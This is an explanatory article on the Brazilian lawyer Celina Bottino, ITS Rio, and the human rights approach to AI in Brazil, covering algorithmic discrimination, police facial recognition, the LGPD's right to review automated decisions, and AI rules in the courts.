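# Celina Bottino on artificial intelligence and human rights in Brazil

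## Who Celina Bottino is and what a human rights approach to AI means

Celina Bottino is a Brazilian human rights lawyer and project director at the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a non-profit that studies how digital technology affects law and society. She began in human rights and came to technology later. She has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2017, mostly by organising meetings and directing projects. This work is part of a wider effort in Brazil to make automated systems respect rights that people already have in law, such as equal treatment, privacy and a fair hearing when an authority makes a decision about them.

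Bottino studied law at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) and then took a master's degree at Harvard. According to CopyrightX's *Celina Beatriz Mendes de Almeida* (2013), a profile for a Harvard copyright course that uses another form of her name, she finished the degree in 2010 with a focus on international human rights. She then held a fellowship at Human Rights Watch, a New York organisation that investigates abuses worldwide, and by December 2013 she was a project lead at ITS Rio. According to an undated biography at platform.coop, a website about cooperatively owned online platforms, she also supervised the human rights clinic at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio, advised Harvard's human rights clinic and did research at ISER, a Rio research organisation. The dates of those three posts are uncertain. In a human rights clinic, law students work on real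 cases under a lawyer's supervision, so the work usually starts with a person's grievance and an authority that has to answer it.

Her title at ITS Rio has since changed from project lead to project director. The latest listing that can be dated is in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice of a closed-door debate ahead of the G20 meetings that Brazil hosted in June 2024. CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank on international relations, lists her there as a director of ITS Rio.

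### The institute behind the work

ITS Rio opened in 2013 and has between 26 and 50 staff, according to *Institute of Technology and Society of Rio*, its entry in Devex's directory of development organisations. Bottino was therefore there in its first year. The institute does research, runs courses and campaigns. In its mission statement, *Keep the Internet Open*, it promises to press governments and companies to protect privacy, free expression and "access to knowledge", and to strengthen the voice of Brazil and other developing countries in debates on regulation. Its reports are therefore best read as the work of a participant in Brazilian technology policy. The institute has also joined the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics.

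The World Economic Forum names Carlos Affonso Souza, a law professor at Rio de Janeiro State University, as one of the institute's directors. According to ITS Rio's *ITS’s Guidelines and Independence* (2017), an unpaid board appoints the officers and decides the lines of research. The document's most important rule for readers of the institute's policy work is that no funder may provide more than 20% of the total budget. Course income and a yearly outside audit offer further protection, and supporters may not interfere in projects or results. These are the institute's own assurances. The cap limits dependence on any single donor, but it does not exclude technology companies, and five donors at the limit could still cover the whole budget.

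Some of the money has gone directly to work on automated decisions. The philanthropic organisation Luminate's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS) 2017 Grant* lists grants of $575,000 over two years, then $900,000 over three years from 2019, and $80,000 in 2021. The two larger grants both mention "algorithmic accountability", meaning that whoever runs an automated system must answer for what it does. If Luminate spread the 2019 grant evenly, it paid $300,000 a year, which under the 20% rule would imply an annual budget of at least $1.5 million. Other support has had little to do with AI. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro* records $275,000 between November 2022 and July 2024 for quadratic voting, a method that lets voters express how strongly they care about an issue.

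The 2017 guidelines also allow members of the institute to "freely express different opinions", so an ITS Rio report is evidence of Bottino's view only if it credits her. The ITS Rio catalogue lists reports on AI in the Brazilian courts, national AI strategies and what Brazil might learn from European regulation, without naming their authors.

### Five steps and a refused claim

Under a human rights approach to AI, one judges a system by its effects on rights people already hold in law, and by who must prevent or repair violations. No text in which Bottino defines the approach has surfaced. Its elements come from human rights law generally, and the division of labour between states and companies comes from the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The analysis has five steps:

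1. The right. One identifies a right in a constitution, treaty or statute that the system affects.
2. The holder. A right belongs to someone, who can demand it whether or not she is a customer of the company or agreed to the use of the software.
3. The state's duty. Public authorities must respect the right in their own conduct and protect people against violations by others, including companies.
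4. The company's responsibility. A firm that builds or runs the system must find out what harm it may cause, prevent or reduce that harm, and account for what it did. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, so any binding force here has to come from national law.
5. The remedy. Somebody with the power to do so must correct the wrong, which may mean reversing a decision, paying compensation or changing the system.

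Brazil's constitution guarantees a monthly payment of one minimum wage to disabled and older people who cannot support themselves or be supported by their families. Suppose a disabled woman applies and the benefit agency's software refuses her within seconds, because a government database still shows wages from a job her husband lost last year. She receives a notice that she does not meet the requirements.

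The woman has a right to the payment itself and a right to due process, which includes knowing the case against her, answering it, receiving reasons and having the decision reviewed. She had no say in the choice of software. The agency must give her a lawful decision, even if a contractor wrote the code, and a reason she can answer. She could produce proof of the dismissal if the reason were "family income above the limit, according to an employment record from last March", but not if it were only "requirements not met". The contractor should have tested how often stale income records lead to wrong refusals and warned the agency about them. To provide a remedy, an official must be able to look at her evidence, grant the payment with arrears and correct the record. A thorough agency would also look for other applicants whom the software refused for the same reason.

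In this case, a human rights approach differs from an ordinary measure of quality. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 2% of a million valid claims. An engineer might reasonably call that a good result, particularly if the clerks who did the job before made more mistakes. But 20,000 people would still be left without money that the constitution promises them, and each would be as entitled to reasons and a review as if hers were the only error. The agency therefore needs a working appeal process even if its error rate is low. This doesn't mean it must go back to clerks, whose mistakes also violate rights.

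### Ethics principles and AI safety

This approach differs from the ethical principles that companies and governments have adopted for AI mainly in what happens after a breach, though the two share much of their vocabulary. Mantelero (2021), in *Electronic Democracy and Digital Justice*, observed that a principles-based approach prevailed in European debates on AI regulation, and that the many lists of principles often built on human rights. When a company abandons its own principle of fairness, the public can complain that it broke a promise. Under a human rights approach, the woman in the example can go to court whatever the contractor promised, because Brazil's constitution forbids any law that would stop the courts from hearing a claim that a right has been violated.

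Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now launched the Toronto Declaration in 2018. It concerns machine learning, the kind of AI that finds patterns in data. According to Elsayed-Ali (2018), in *Toronto Declaration aims to put human rights front & centre in development*, it aimed to make human rights central to how people develop and use the technology. Although the Declaration is non-binding, it belongs with the human rights approach because it refers governments and companies to obligations that exist independently of it.

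Researchers who work on the safety of advanced AI instead study whether very capable systems do what their developers intend, whether people could use them to cause large-scale harm, and whether humans could lose control of them. The benefit software would hardly interest them, because it did exactly what its developers intended and might consist of a few lines of code that compare a family's income with a limit. They may also have good reason to worry about a dangerous capability before anyone can identify a person whose rights it has violated. One institution can still address both concerns, as in the AI Safety and Opportunities Institute (AISO) that ITS Rio and CEBRI proposed for Brazil in 2025.

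Interest in AI as a human rights issue extends well beyond ITS Rio. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, Brazil's then chief justice, Luís Roberto Barroso (2024), discussed the technology's promises, risks and regulation. Academics and activists from across Latin America met in Rio for three days to discuss the future of AI "from a human rights and social justice perspective", and Derechos Digitales' *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, and Social Justice* (2025) summarises their discussions. Adding social justice broadens the question from how a system affects a person's existing rights to what kind of technology the region should build.

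### Are rights too general for engineers?

The main practical objection to the approach is that "equality" is too imprecise to implement in software. An engineer who wants the benefit software to treat two regions equally could make sure that it refuses the same share of valid claims in both, or that a refusal is equally likely to be correct in both. If the share of valid claims differs between the regions, software that makes mistakes generally cannot do both, so the engineer still has to choose between them. Procedural rights raise a similar difficulty. In December 2017 Malavika Jayaram of the Digital Asia Hub, a research organisation, told a conference session that the European Union's data protection regulation required a right to explanation, but that "no one knows how to implement this". The wording comes from Bottino's notes of the session (Bottino 2017, in *Artificial Intelligence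 and Inclusion*).

Defenders of the approach can reply that legislatures, courts and agencies have spent decades turning general rights into particular rules, and that much of this work also applies to software. Brazilian law defines who is poor enough to qualify for the benefit, and administrative procedure gives the applicant a right of defence. An engineer can turn such rules into requirements that a system store the record that led to each refusal, show it to the applicant, and pass contested cases to an official with authority to decide otherwise. Brazil also has a law closer to the technology, the General Data Protection Law (LGPD), Law 13.709 of 2018, which governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees how the courts are run, has discussed AI as a question of access to justice at a seminar on human dignity held with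 the United Nations Development Programme (CNJ, 2025).

This reply seems to succeed for procedure but only partly for statistics. An engineer can learn from the law that a refusal needs a reason and an appeal, but the law seldom specifies how many wrong refusals are tolerable or which of two incompatible measures of equality should prevail. Someone with public authority has to decide both, preferably before the agency buys the software, and until then the objection remains partly valid.

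### What Bottino herself has said about AI

Few of Bottino's own statements on AI are on record, and no signed article or interview has been found in which she gives a general account of AI and human rights. Two short documents from around the time of a 2017 symposium on AI and inclusion in Rio carry her name, but in both she writes largely on behalf of others.

The longer one is the report that contains Jayaram's remark. It covers a session on 18 December 2017 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy. Bottino organised the session and took the notes, Souza moderated, and about 110 people attended. Her list of key issues comes closest to her own framing, though it too summarises what participants discussed. It includes "how developing countries may play a role in this discussion" and, under the ownership of AI, "how to reconcile the benefits of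 AI and make it inclusive". Her summary is also selective. It omits Kyung-Sin Park of the group Open Net Korea, whose contribution appears in Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence and inclusion* (2017), an independent account of the same session.

One passage in her notes comes close to the human rights approach. Participants complained that the debate about AI treated people as users or consumers, which is a market perspective. In her paraphrase, "Notions like inclusion and agency are political notions." A consumer who dislikes a product can buy from someone else, but the woman whose benefit claim failed has no other agency to apply to and depends on what she can demand as a right. Bottino attributed the complaint to the participants and did not connect it to rights in the report.

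The other document is an undated message to the symposium's network, which Bottino signed as project director for both the Harvard and ITS Rio teams. It announces a web page on the results, and she writes that the contacts people made in Rio "have already begun influencing our AI & inclusion work". CEBRI's notice of the 2024 debate, which Microsoft supported, lists her as a participant but includes no remarks by her.

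In both texts she signed, Bottino describes the problem as one of "inclusion" and does not use the phrase "human rights". That phrase comes from her training, her earlier posts and her biography at platform.coop, which describes her as an expert on human rights and technology.

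## Discrimination and inclusion

The event behind both of those texts, the Global Symposium on AI and Inclusion, took place from 8 to 10 November 2017 at the Museum of Tomorrow, a science museum in Rio. ITS Rio and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society organised it on behalf of a worldwide network of internet research centres. According to ITS Rio's page on the event, *Global Symposium*, its purpose was to address the opportunities and challenges of AI "through the lens of inclusion". The organisers were particularly concerned that poor people, women, ethnic minorities and disabled people would benefit less from the technology and suffer more from it.

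About 170 people attended the symposium. They came from more than 40 countries, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *IDRC Global Symposium on AI & Inclusion Outputs* (2018), a collection of session notes and research questions for one of the funders, Canada's International Development Research Centre. The center's shorter account, *Charting a Roadmap to Ensure AI Benefits All*, gives the figure as "more than 20 nations".

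### What came out of the symposium

The participants produced far more questions than findings. The largest group of questions concerned definitions, such as what inclusion means and how a machine's biases compare with human ones. The organisers, who sorted the questions, attributed this partly to the academic audience.

Some participants criticized the event's theme of inclusion, objecting that it leaves under-represented communities with the work of joining a discussion that others have set up. They preferred "self-determination", meaning that communities steer the systems and policies that affect them. In a session on data, many felt stuck between exclusion and what they called digital colonialism, in which a company provides a service and exploits the people who use it. They cited Free Basics, a Facebook app that offered free access to some internet services and that India rejected.

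Participants from several developing countries also described an "AI excitement stage" in their countries, with little criticism of the technology. One count for India listed 4 articles critical of AI and 220 about its potential. The practical proposals included independent audits, a fairness certificate and a human rights assessment of AI decision-making. But participants did not settle who should do the audits, or whether auditors should examine a system's code or its effects on people.

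The symposium's session notes record contributions by Bottino's colleagues Carlos Affonso Souza, Ronaldo Lemos and Fabro Steibel, but none by Bottino. Her documented involvement came afterwards, in the December session and the message about the results that she signed for the Berkman Klein Center and ITS Rio.

### Equal treatment and a fair share

The symposium combined two separable ideas, algorithmic discrimination and inclusion. Algorithmic discrimination is unjustified worse treatment of a group that results from an automated system's data, design or use. Inclusion means that under-represented groups have a fair share in AI's benefits, in its design and in decisions about it. ITS Rio's workshop proposal *Inteligência Artificial e Inclusão* (2018) linked the two. It observed that disadvantaged groups usually had neither access to AI nor a part in debates about it, and that this encouraged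 more unequal and discriminatory outcomes.

An AI system can treat its users equally and still fail on inclusion. Suppose a city's clinics introduce an app that listens to patients and books their appointments, and keep the old booking counter open. The app understands Black and white patients equally well and finds them equally early slots, so it doesn't discriminate among its users. But it needs mobile data, and a 2021 survey found that Brazilians in the lower income classes had internet access only until the 23rd of the month. Among them, 42% of Black people and 38% of others were limited to apps that phone companies exempt from data charges, according to a chapter of Silva and Silva's *Artificial Intelligence and Racial Discrimination in Brazil* (2024). Many patients would therefore have to book at the counter for the last week of every month.

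Now suppose the clinics pay for the data and hire developers from the poorest districts. The new team adds a feature that predicts who will miss an appointment and gives those patients the least convenient slots. Residents of a district with few buses have missed more appointments, so a punctual woman who lives there waits longer because of her neighbours' records. The app discriminates even though everybody now has access and people from poor districts helped to design it.

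### How bias enters a system

According to Bottino's notes, Urs Gasser of the Berkman Klein Center said at the December session that bias comes from the dataset, the people who create a system, and society. Paula Guedes gave a fuller account in *Discriminação tecnológica* (2020), her final paper for a law research group at ITS Rio. Its arguments are her own and not an institutional position. Most of her examples come from the United States.

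Data can carry bias because they record an unequal past. Guedes's main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it overstated the risk for Black people and understated it for white people. Guedes attributes this mainly to historical records of arrests and convictions, which reflect racist policing. Data can also include too few people from some groups. If developers train face recognition software on many white faces and few Black ones, it has less material for learning to distinguish one Black person from another.

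Labels, the answers that developers give the software to learn from, cause a related problem that Guedes does not treat separately. A developer who wants to predict crime usually has to use arrests instead. Suppose 100 people in each of two districts carry illegal drugs, and police catch 20 in the district they patrol heavily and 5 in the other. Software trained on those arrests will rate the first district as four times as risky, although its residents behave no differently. Labels may also explain a Brazilian case from the symposium. Lucas Santana of the group Desabafo Social showed that a search for "family" in a stock photo library returned only white families, and that users had to type "black family" to see Black families. This could happen if the people who tagged the photographs mentioned race only when the family was Black.

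Removing race from the data does not solve the problem, because other facts, called proxies, can stand in for it. Guedes points to education, employment and income, which risk assessment programs use and which differ between Black and white people in an unequal society. In the clinic example, the district with few buses would be a proxy if most of its residents were Black.

Bias can also enter when an organisation puts a system to use. Guedes criticises companies for releasing face recognition before testing it enough. She cites a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which examined 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Most were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or Asian face than a white one. She also cites research in which Microsoft's software correctly guessed the gender of only 79.2% of Black women, and IBM's only 65.3%, though guessing gender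 is a different task from recognising a person. Today's software may well do better on both tasks.

Guedes gives considerable weight to who builds the systems. In 2020 women made up 32.5% of Google's workforce and Black people 5.5%, and she argues that developers pass their assumptions on to their products. More varied teams might notice problems sooner, but the staffing figures do not show how much difference this makes. A representative team that trained its software on the same arrest records would still get biased predictions. Guedes says that the problem is mainly social, political and economic, and that better modelling alone will not solve it.

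### Police facial recognition in Brazil

A police facial recognition system compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. When the similarity exceeds a set threshold, the software sends an alert, and an officer decides whether to stop the person. Blavatnik School of Government's *Brazil* (2026), a University of Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, reports that Brazil had adopted 506 facial recognition systems by March 2026, with a projected reach of about 87 million people, or 41% of the population. Two years earlier, a chapter in Silva and Silva put the figures at 195 projects and more than 67 million people. If the two counts are comparable, the number of systems has grown much faster than the number of people they cover.

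In 2019 police in Rio arrested a Black woman after software wrongly matched her image from a camera in Copacabana to a suspect. The Blavatnik School of Government notes that the suspect was already serving a sentence. The police therefore no longer needed that person on their watchlist, and either a more accurate algorithm or an up-to-date list would have prevented the arrest.

The arrest happened during a pilot project that began at Carnival with 34 cameras. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, reports that the cameras captured 2,993,692 facial images in the first phase and the software reported 2,465 matches, or 0.082%. That percentage includes both right and wrong matches, so it is not an error rate. Operators discarded false matches immediately, and researchers who studied the project complained that it lacked the measures needed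 to judge its performance.

Campaigners also often say that 90% of the people arrested with the help of facial recognition in 2019 were Black. The figure comes from a count, described in the same chapter, of 151 arrests in four states. Researchers knew the person's race in only 42 of these cases, and 90.5% of those 42 people were Black. Black people made up 66.7% of Brazil's prisoners that year. The figure is weak evidence that the software made more mistakes with Black faces, since it also depends on who was on the watchlist and where the cameras were.

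An invented example shows how these factors work. Cameras scan 100,000 different people, half from group A and half from group B, and 10 of them are wanted. The software finds all 10. It also wrongly matches 0.1% of the other people in group A, which produces about 50 false alerts, and 0.5% of those in group B, which produces about 250. The table compares this with two variations.

| Situation | False alerts, group A | False alerts, group B | Correct alerts |
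|---|---|---|---|
| False match rates of 0.1% and 0.5% | 50 | 250 | 10 of 310 (3%) |
| 0.1% for both groups | 50 | 50 | 10 of 110 (9%) |
| 0.1% for both, but 80% of the people scanned are from group B | 20 | 80 | 10 of 110 (9%) |

Software that is right at least 99.5% of the time about people who are not wanted still produces 30 false alerts for every correct one, because almost nobody in the crowd is wanted. Equal error rates remove two thirds of the false alerts, but ten out of eleven alerts are still wrong. If the police put most of their cameras where group B lives, most false alerts are again about its members, even though the error rates are now equal.

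### Better software or a ban

Supporters of keeping and improving the systems can point to results. Between March and October 2019, the Rio project led to 63 arrests, and police found two missing people. São Paulo's city government runs Smart Sampa, a network of about 40,000 cameras, up to half of them privately owned. The city says it limits access to the data and how long it keeps them, and that AI supports human decisions without replacing them. Supporters see false matches as a defect that developers can reduce with more varied training photographs and separate tests for each group. Police can also raise the similarity threshold, though they will then miss more of the people they are looking for. A ban would not end mistaken arrests, since officers who work from a photograph or a description also stop the wrong people.

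Since 2022 a campaign called Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira, roughly "take my face out of your sights", has sought to ban police use of facial recognition. Pedro Monteiro, a member, sets out the case in Silva and Silva. He describes a young man whom police held at gunpoint in front of his mother, and another who spent 26 days in jail, both after false matches. His main argument is that Brazilian police already target Black people, so even flawless cameras would help them make more of the same arrests, which in Bahia have mainly been for drug offences, robbery and theft. He also objects to the cost, saying the money could go to health care or sanitation. In 2021 Bahia announced an expansion to 76 more cities under a contract worth R$665 million.

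Monteiro's account of Smart Sampa supports his point about policing with a problem that better face matching would not have solved. The original tender allowed for software that would identify "vadiagem", or vagrancy, a charge long used against Black people. The city removed that provision after protests from civil society and the Black movement.

*Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* similarly warns that debate about how to make the technology fair can distract from the question of whether the police need it, but it does not recommend a ban. Its recommendations include rules from the national data protection authority and requiring public bodies to publish where they use the systems, with whom they share the data and how many crimes they solve.

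This disagreement had already come up at the symposium over airport body scanners, which flag people whose bodies do not fit the machine's male or female template. A participant wondered whether the answer was to add such people to the database, then said, "Maybe we shouldn't have the system at all." Face recognition raises the same difficulty. Adding more photographs of Black Brazilians to the training data would probably reduce false matches, but it would also make Black Brazilians easier to watch.

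Whether the cameras are justified depends largely on what the police use them for. The hundred brief identity checks in the second row of the table might be justified to find ten murderers, but hardly to find ten shoplifters. A city that wants to keep its system should at least state which offences justify it and publish its false alerts by race. Until it does, promising better software is a weak answer to those who want a ban.

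Guedes criticises the premature use of face recognition and calls for more diverse teams and for performance measures based on human rights. She does not propose a ban, and her paper does not commit Bottino or ITS Rio to a position on one.

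## Privacy and due process in automated decisions

Bottino has no known statements on data protection law or automated decisions. Her closest documented work is ITS Rio's *Good ID in Latin America* (2020), a report on digital identity that she edited with Clara Langevin. Because she is credited as an editor, the report's arguments may not all be her own.

A digital identity lets people prove who they are without meeting an official in person. The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network paid for a year-long project on the subject, which included interviews in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru. The project's guiding principle was inclusion, meaning that anyone who wants a digital identity should be able to get one, but nobody should be forced to have one.

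The report distinguishes authentication, which confirms that a person is who she claims to be, from authorisation, which determines which services she can receive. Automated decisions about credit or benefits are a form of authorisation, but they depend on authentication. If a scanner cannot read a bricklayer's worn fingerprints, the system may never assess his claim, leaving him no decision on its merits to appeal.

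Several of the report's recommendations concern what people can do when a system fails them. It treats it as a sign of bad practice when a bank gives people no way to complain or to see the history of their own data. It also recommends that governments assess their whole identification system, including its legal protections, before using biometric data such as fingerprints to distribute benefits. Governments seem to have paid little attention to this advice. Derechos Digitales later found that all twelve Latin American countries it studied were collecting biometric data for digital identity without first assessing the effects on human rights.

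### What the LGPD requires

The LGPD has been in force since September 2020 and also applies to the courts. Brazil's constitution has listed the protection of personal data as a fundamental right since 2022. ITS Rio's *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD) e Setor Público* (2019), a guide for public bodies with no named authors, summarises the law's principles. The most important ones for AI are purpose, necessity and non-discrimination.

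The principle of purpose requires an organisation to have a legitimate and specific reason for using personal data, and to tell people what that reason is. A bank that records where its customers' phones are in order to detect fraud cannot simply reuse those records to set credit limits. The principle of necessity limits an organisation to the data that the task requires. This is awkward for machine-learning developers, who often find out which data are useful only by trying them.

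The non-discrimination principle forbids using data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. Because it refers to "purposes", it is arguable whether it covers a bank that never meant to discriminate but whose software relies on a proxy for race, such as a postcode.

The law also has large exceptions. It does not apply to data that the authorities use solely for public security or criminal investigation, so it gives little direct protection against police face recognition. Congress is supposed to cover those uses in a separate law that respects due process. The national data protection authority, ANPD, can warn a public body, publicise its violation or block its data, but cannot fine it. A benefit agency that wrongly refuses people therefore risks a lighter penalty than a bank that does the same.

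### One refused loan

Article 20 of the LGPD gives people a right to seek review of a decision that affects their interests if the decision was fully automated. It expressly includes decisions that define a person's credit profile. For example, a street vendor could seek review if software alone refused his application for a R$5,000 loan in a bank's app.

The vendor can ask the bank for clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the refusal. The bank may withhold trade secrets, but ANPD may then audit its system for discrimination. Suppose the bank replies that unpaid debts count heavily and that he owes a shop R$800, a debt he paid two years ago. Under Article 18 he can make the bank correct its record, and under Article 20 he can ask it to review the refusal. The software runs again on the corrected record and approves the loan.

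A machine can do that kind of review well, but it is much less useful when the fault is in the criteria. Suppose the software also marks down anyone whose income varies from month to month. The vendor earns most of his money in summer and has never missed a payment, but a second run will mark him down again. A loan officer could read three years of his bank statements and see that he can repay.

The LGPD of 2018 gave people a right to have automated decisions reviewed "by a natural person", meaning a human being. In December 2018 the president deleted those words through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. Congress tried to restore human review in Law 13.853 of 2019, with a new paragraph that left the details to ANPD. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph, and Congress let the veto stand. *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados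 Pessoais (LGPD)* (Cavalcanti, Paiva and colleagues, 2020), an annotated edition of the law, marks the 2019 changes. Article 20 still guarantees a review, but a bank may have software carry it out.

Bolsonaro's stated reason was that human review would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. In a legal article on the right to review, Sardinha accepts that the requirement could discourage digital businesses to some extent, but warns that unfair and discriminatory decisions may persist without it.

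The cost of reviews depends mostly on how many people ask for one. Suppose a lender refuses 200,000 applications a year and each review takes 20 minutes. If 5% of those applicants asked for a review, the lender would need about 3,300 hours of work, or roughly two full-time employees. If all of them asked, it would need nearly forty. A large bank could easily afford two, and the vetoed paragraph made allowance for small firms by requiring ANPD to consider a company's size and the volume of data it handled. The case for the veto therefore looks weak, unless most refused applicants would ask for a review.

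European law gives people subject to automated decisions a stronger position than Brazil's LGPD does. Almada and Maranhão argue in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Brazil* that the two sets of rules differ. The EU regulation gives people the right not to be subject to automated decisions that have serious effects. Where it allows exceptions for contracts or consent, it requires human intervention on request. Under the LGPD, a company may automate decisions from the outset, and the customer has to object afterwards.

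Brazil has not yet settled what counts as an adequate review. ANPD put AI, and Article 20 in particular, on its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026, and a technical note (ANPD, 2025) compiles the answers to its call for public comment.

### When a person confirms the result

The bank could avoid Article 20 almost entirely by having an employee confirm the software's decisions. Once she confirms a refusal, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the software becomes decision support. The vendor may then lose his right to the criteria and to a review, even if the employee confirms 300 refusals a day without opening a file.

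The gap has some justification. When an employee actually examines the application, the vendor has already had the human attention that a review is meant to provide. It would also be odd to apply the article to every official who uses a spreadsheet. But the law's test is whether a person took part, which someone can do without exercising any judgment.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that the agency's calculation of a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Brazilian judges could interpret Article 20 in the same way. Such a ruling should eventually appear in the searchable database that accompanies *Relatório do Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (2026), the fifth edition of Cedis/IDP and Jusbrasil's survey of rulings on the LGPD.

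### Six students and 78 million cases

Brazil's courts make heavy use of decision-support tools, and a judge's decision can harm someone far more than being refused a loan. In early 2020, six master's students at Columbia University studied these tools for the CNJ, with ITS Rio as their partner, in a consulting project that counted towards their degrees. ITS Rio published the study, *The Future of AI in the Brazilian Judicial System* (2020).

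No evidence connects Bottino with the students' work. The acknowledgements in ITS Rio's English edition thank the institute without naming any of its staff. Her colleague Lemos (2020) names only the students' supervisor, André Corrêa d'Almeida, in the newspaper column *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*.

The students described a system under enormous pressure, with 78 million pending cases in 92 courts. Using a slightly higher figure of 80 million cases and 18,000 judges, they calculated that each judge would have to handle about 4,400 cases a year, which assumes the courts clear the whole backlog in one year. Each judge would then have roughly 25 minutes per case, including hearings.

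Courts had responded by building their own tools, often without telling the CNJ or each other. Hércules, in Alagoas, relieved clerks of sorting routine requests. Victor, at the Supreme Federal Tribunal, recognised patterns in scanned legal documents. Sócrates, at the Superior Court of Justice, examined appeals, found precedents and recommended what to do, though a judge always made the final decision. In Rio Grande do Norte, a tool called Poti blocked and unblocked people's bank accounts through a link to the Central Bank. The students did not describe what a judge checked before Poti acted.

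They found no tool that made a judicial decision entirely by itself and concluded that there was "no problem regarding human oversight". This does not follow, because a judge with 25 minutes for a case may adopt a recommendation without examining it, and the study contains no observations of judges using the tools. Some judges they interviewed were wary because the tools still made mistakes and the judges could not find out what safeguards protected the data.

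The evidence was also thin. The students had one semester, and the pandemic forced them to cancel their research trip to Brasília and Rio. They interviewed only four judges, two from Acre's state court and two from federal courts, along with technical staff at the CNJ and data protection lawyers. They acknowledged that their list of tools might be incomplete. The study is useful as an early inventory and a set of proposals, but it cannot show how AI affected litigants.

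The students' proposals were still sensible. They wanted the CNJ to adopt common principles, keep judges in charge of decisions, and survey every tool in use. Their questionnaire asked whether a tool used personal data, whether anyone had checked its training data for bias, and whether court staff could explain how it reached its results. They recommended that the CNJ inventory the personal data involved and write purchasing rules that complied with the LGPD. They also wanted courts to keep testing their tools for accuracy and fair outcomes, and the CNJ to set minimum scores.

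The choice of score matters because high accuracy can hide many wrong flags, as it does with face recognition. For example, a tool might search 1,000 appeals for the 100 that an existing precedent settles. Suppose it flags 90 of them, misses 10, and wrongly flags 30 others. It has classified 960 appeals correctly, so its accuracy is 96%. Its recall, the share of the relevant appeals that it found, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 75%. One in four people whose appeals are flagged may therefore lose because of a precedent that doesn't apply to their case.

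### What binds the courts now

The CNJ issued Resolution 332, its first general rules on AI, in August 2020, three months after the study appeared. The resolution covered ethics, transparency and governance, much as the students had proposed. The CNJ had asked for the study and may well have used it, but the timing does not prove that. The resolution was designed mainly for tools that help manage cases, and generative AI, which can write a whole draft ruling, made it out of date.

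After a public hearing in September 2024, the National Council of Justice (CNJ) updated its rules with *Resolution No. 615/2025*. The table shows some of the students' proposals alongside the resolution.

| Columbia students, 2020 | Resolution 615, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Judges keep the final word | Courts may not use tools whose results nobody can review or change |
| Courts make their tools transparent | Courts publish reports and explain results "whenever technically possible" |
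| Courts test for accuracy and fairness | Courts audit high-risk tools regularly, and must fix a biased tool or stop using it |
| Tools respect the LGPD | Training data must comply with the LGPD, and courts must anonymise confidential data |

The resolution goes further than the students did by banning certain uses outright. Courts may not base a ruling on software that predicts from someone's traits or behaviour whether they will commit a crime, which rules out a Brazilian version of COMPAS. Courts also may not use software that ranks people by social status or personal traits to judge how believable testimony is. The resolution also forbids emotion recognition from biometric data.

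The provisions on decision support are weaker. Resolution 615 includes human participation at every stage of a tool's development and introduction as a founding principle, but exempts auxiliary tools, including those that provide "decision-making support". Other articles partly make up for this by requiring human supervision in proportion to the risk and by naming due process and the ability to contest results among the governing principles. Even so, the exemption covers the kind of tool that Article 20 of the LGPD also leaves out.

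Each court also classifies the risk of the tools it builds or buys, although a national committee can overrule it. The bar association and public prosecutors may see the impact assessments and ask the committee to consider an audit when there are signs that a tool violates rights. The article that gives them these powers does not mention individual litigants. A litigant who suspects that software misread her appeal would normally have to persuade one of these bodies to act, or appeal again without knowing what the tool did. She might not even know that the court used one, because the resolution provides for telling people about AI only "where applicable".

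The judge is the main safeguard when AI drafts a ruling. Itabira Online, a local news site, reported in February 2025 that judges must interpret, check and revise anything AI writes for them and remain fully responsible for the decision. Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the CNJ member who supervised the new rules, promised that nobody would be "judged by a robot". Making judges responsible establishes who must answer for a bad ruling, but it does less to ensure that they read the draft closely.

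AI use in Brazilian courts has grown faster than research on whether it complies with the rules. Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) reports that 62 of 91 courts declared a total of 140 AI projects in 2023. Of these, 63 were in use or well into development, and the number in use had more than tripled since 2020. Because these figures come from the courts' own declarations of their projects, they indicate how common AI has become but do not measure compliance.

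FGV (2025) measured courts, including the Superior Court of Justice, a federal regional court and the court of the Federal District, against Resolution 332, so its report cannot show whether they obey the stricter rules that followed. The report's independence is also limited. According to FGV's *Study analyzes AI in courts based on National Justice Council’s ethics*, the centre that produced it works under Luis Felipe Salomão, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice. Monteiro and Lins, in *Governança Algorítmica no Judiciário*, call Resolution 615 a relevant attempt to regulate AI in the courts, but they critically analyze the rules without counting how many courts comply, and no such count has surfaced.

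### Is a faster court a fairer one?

Supporters of AI in the courts can argue that delay also violates rights. Brazil's constitution guarantees a trial within a reasonable time, and Resolution 615 lists this right alongside due process. A patient who needs a medicine now gains little from a careful judgment in three years. *Continuities and disruptions in the National Council of Justice’s strategy* (2024) quotes Fábio Porto, a judge who helped launch the CNJ's technology programme in the courts, as saying "To innovate is risky, but we have to take the risk". However, litigants would bear much of that risk, and most have no say in it.

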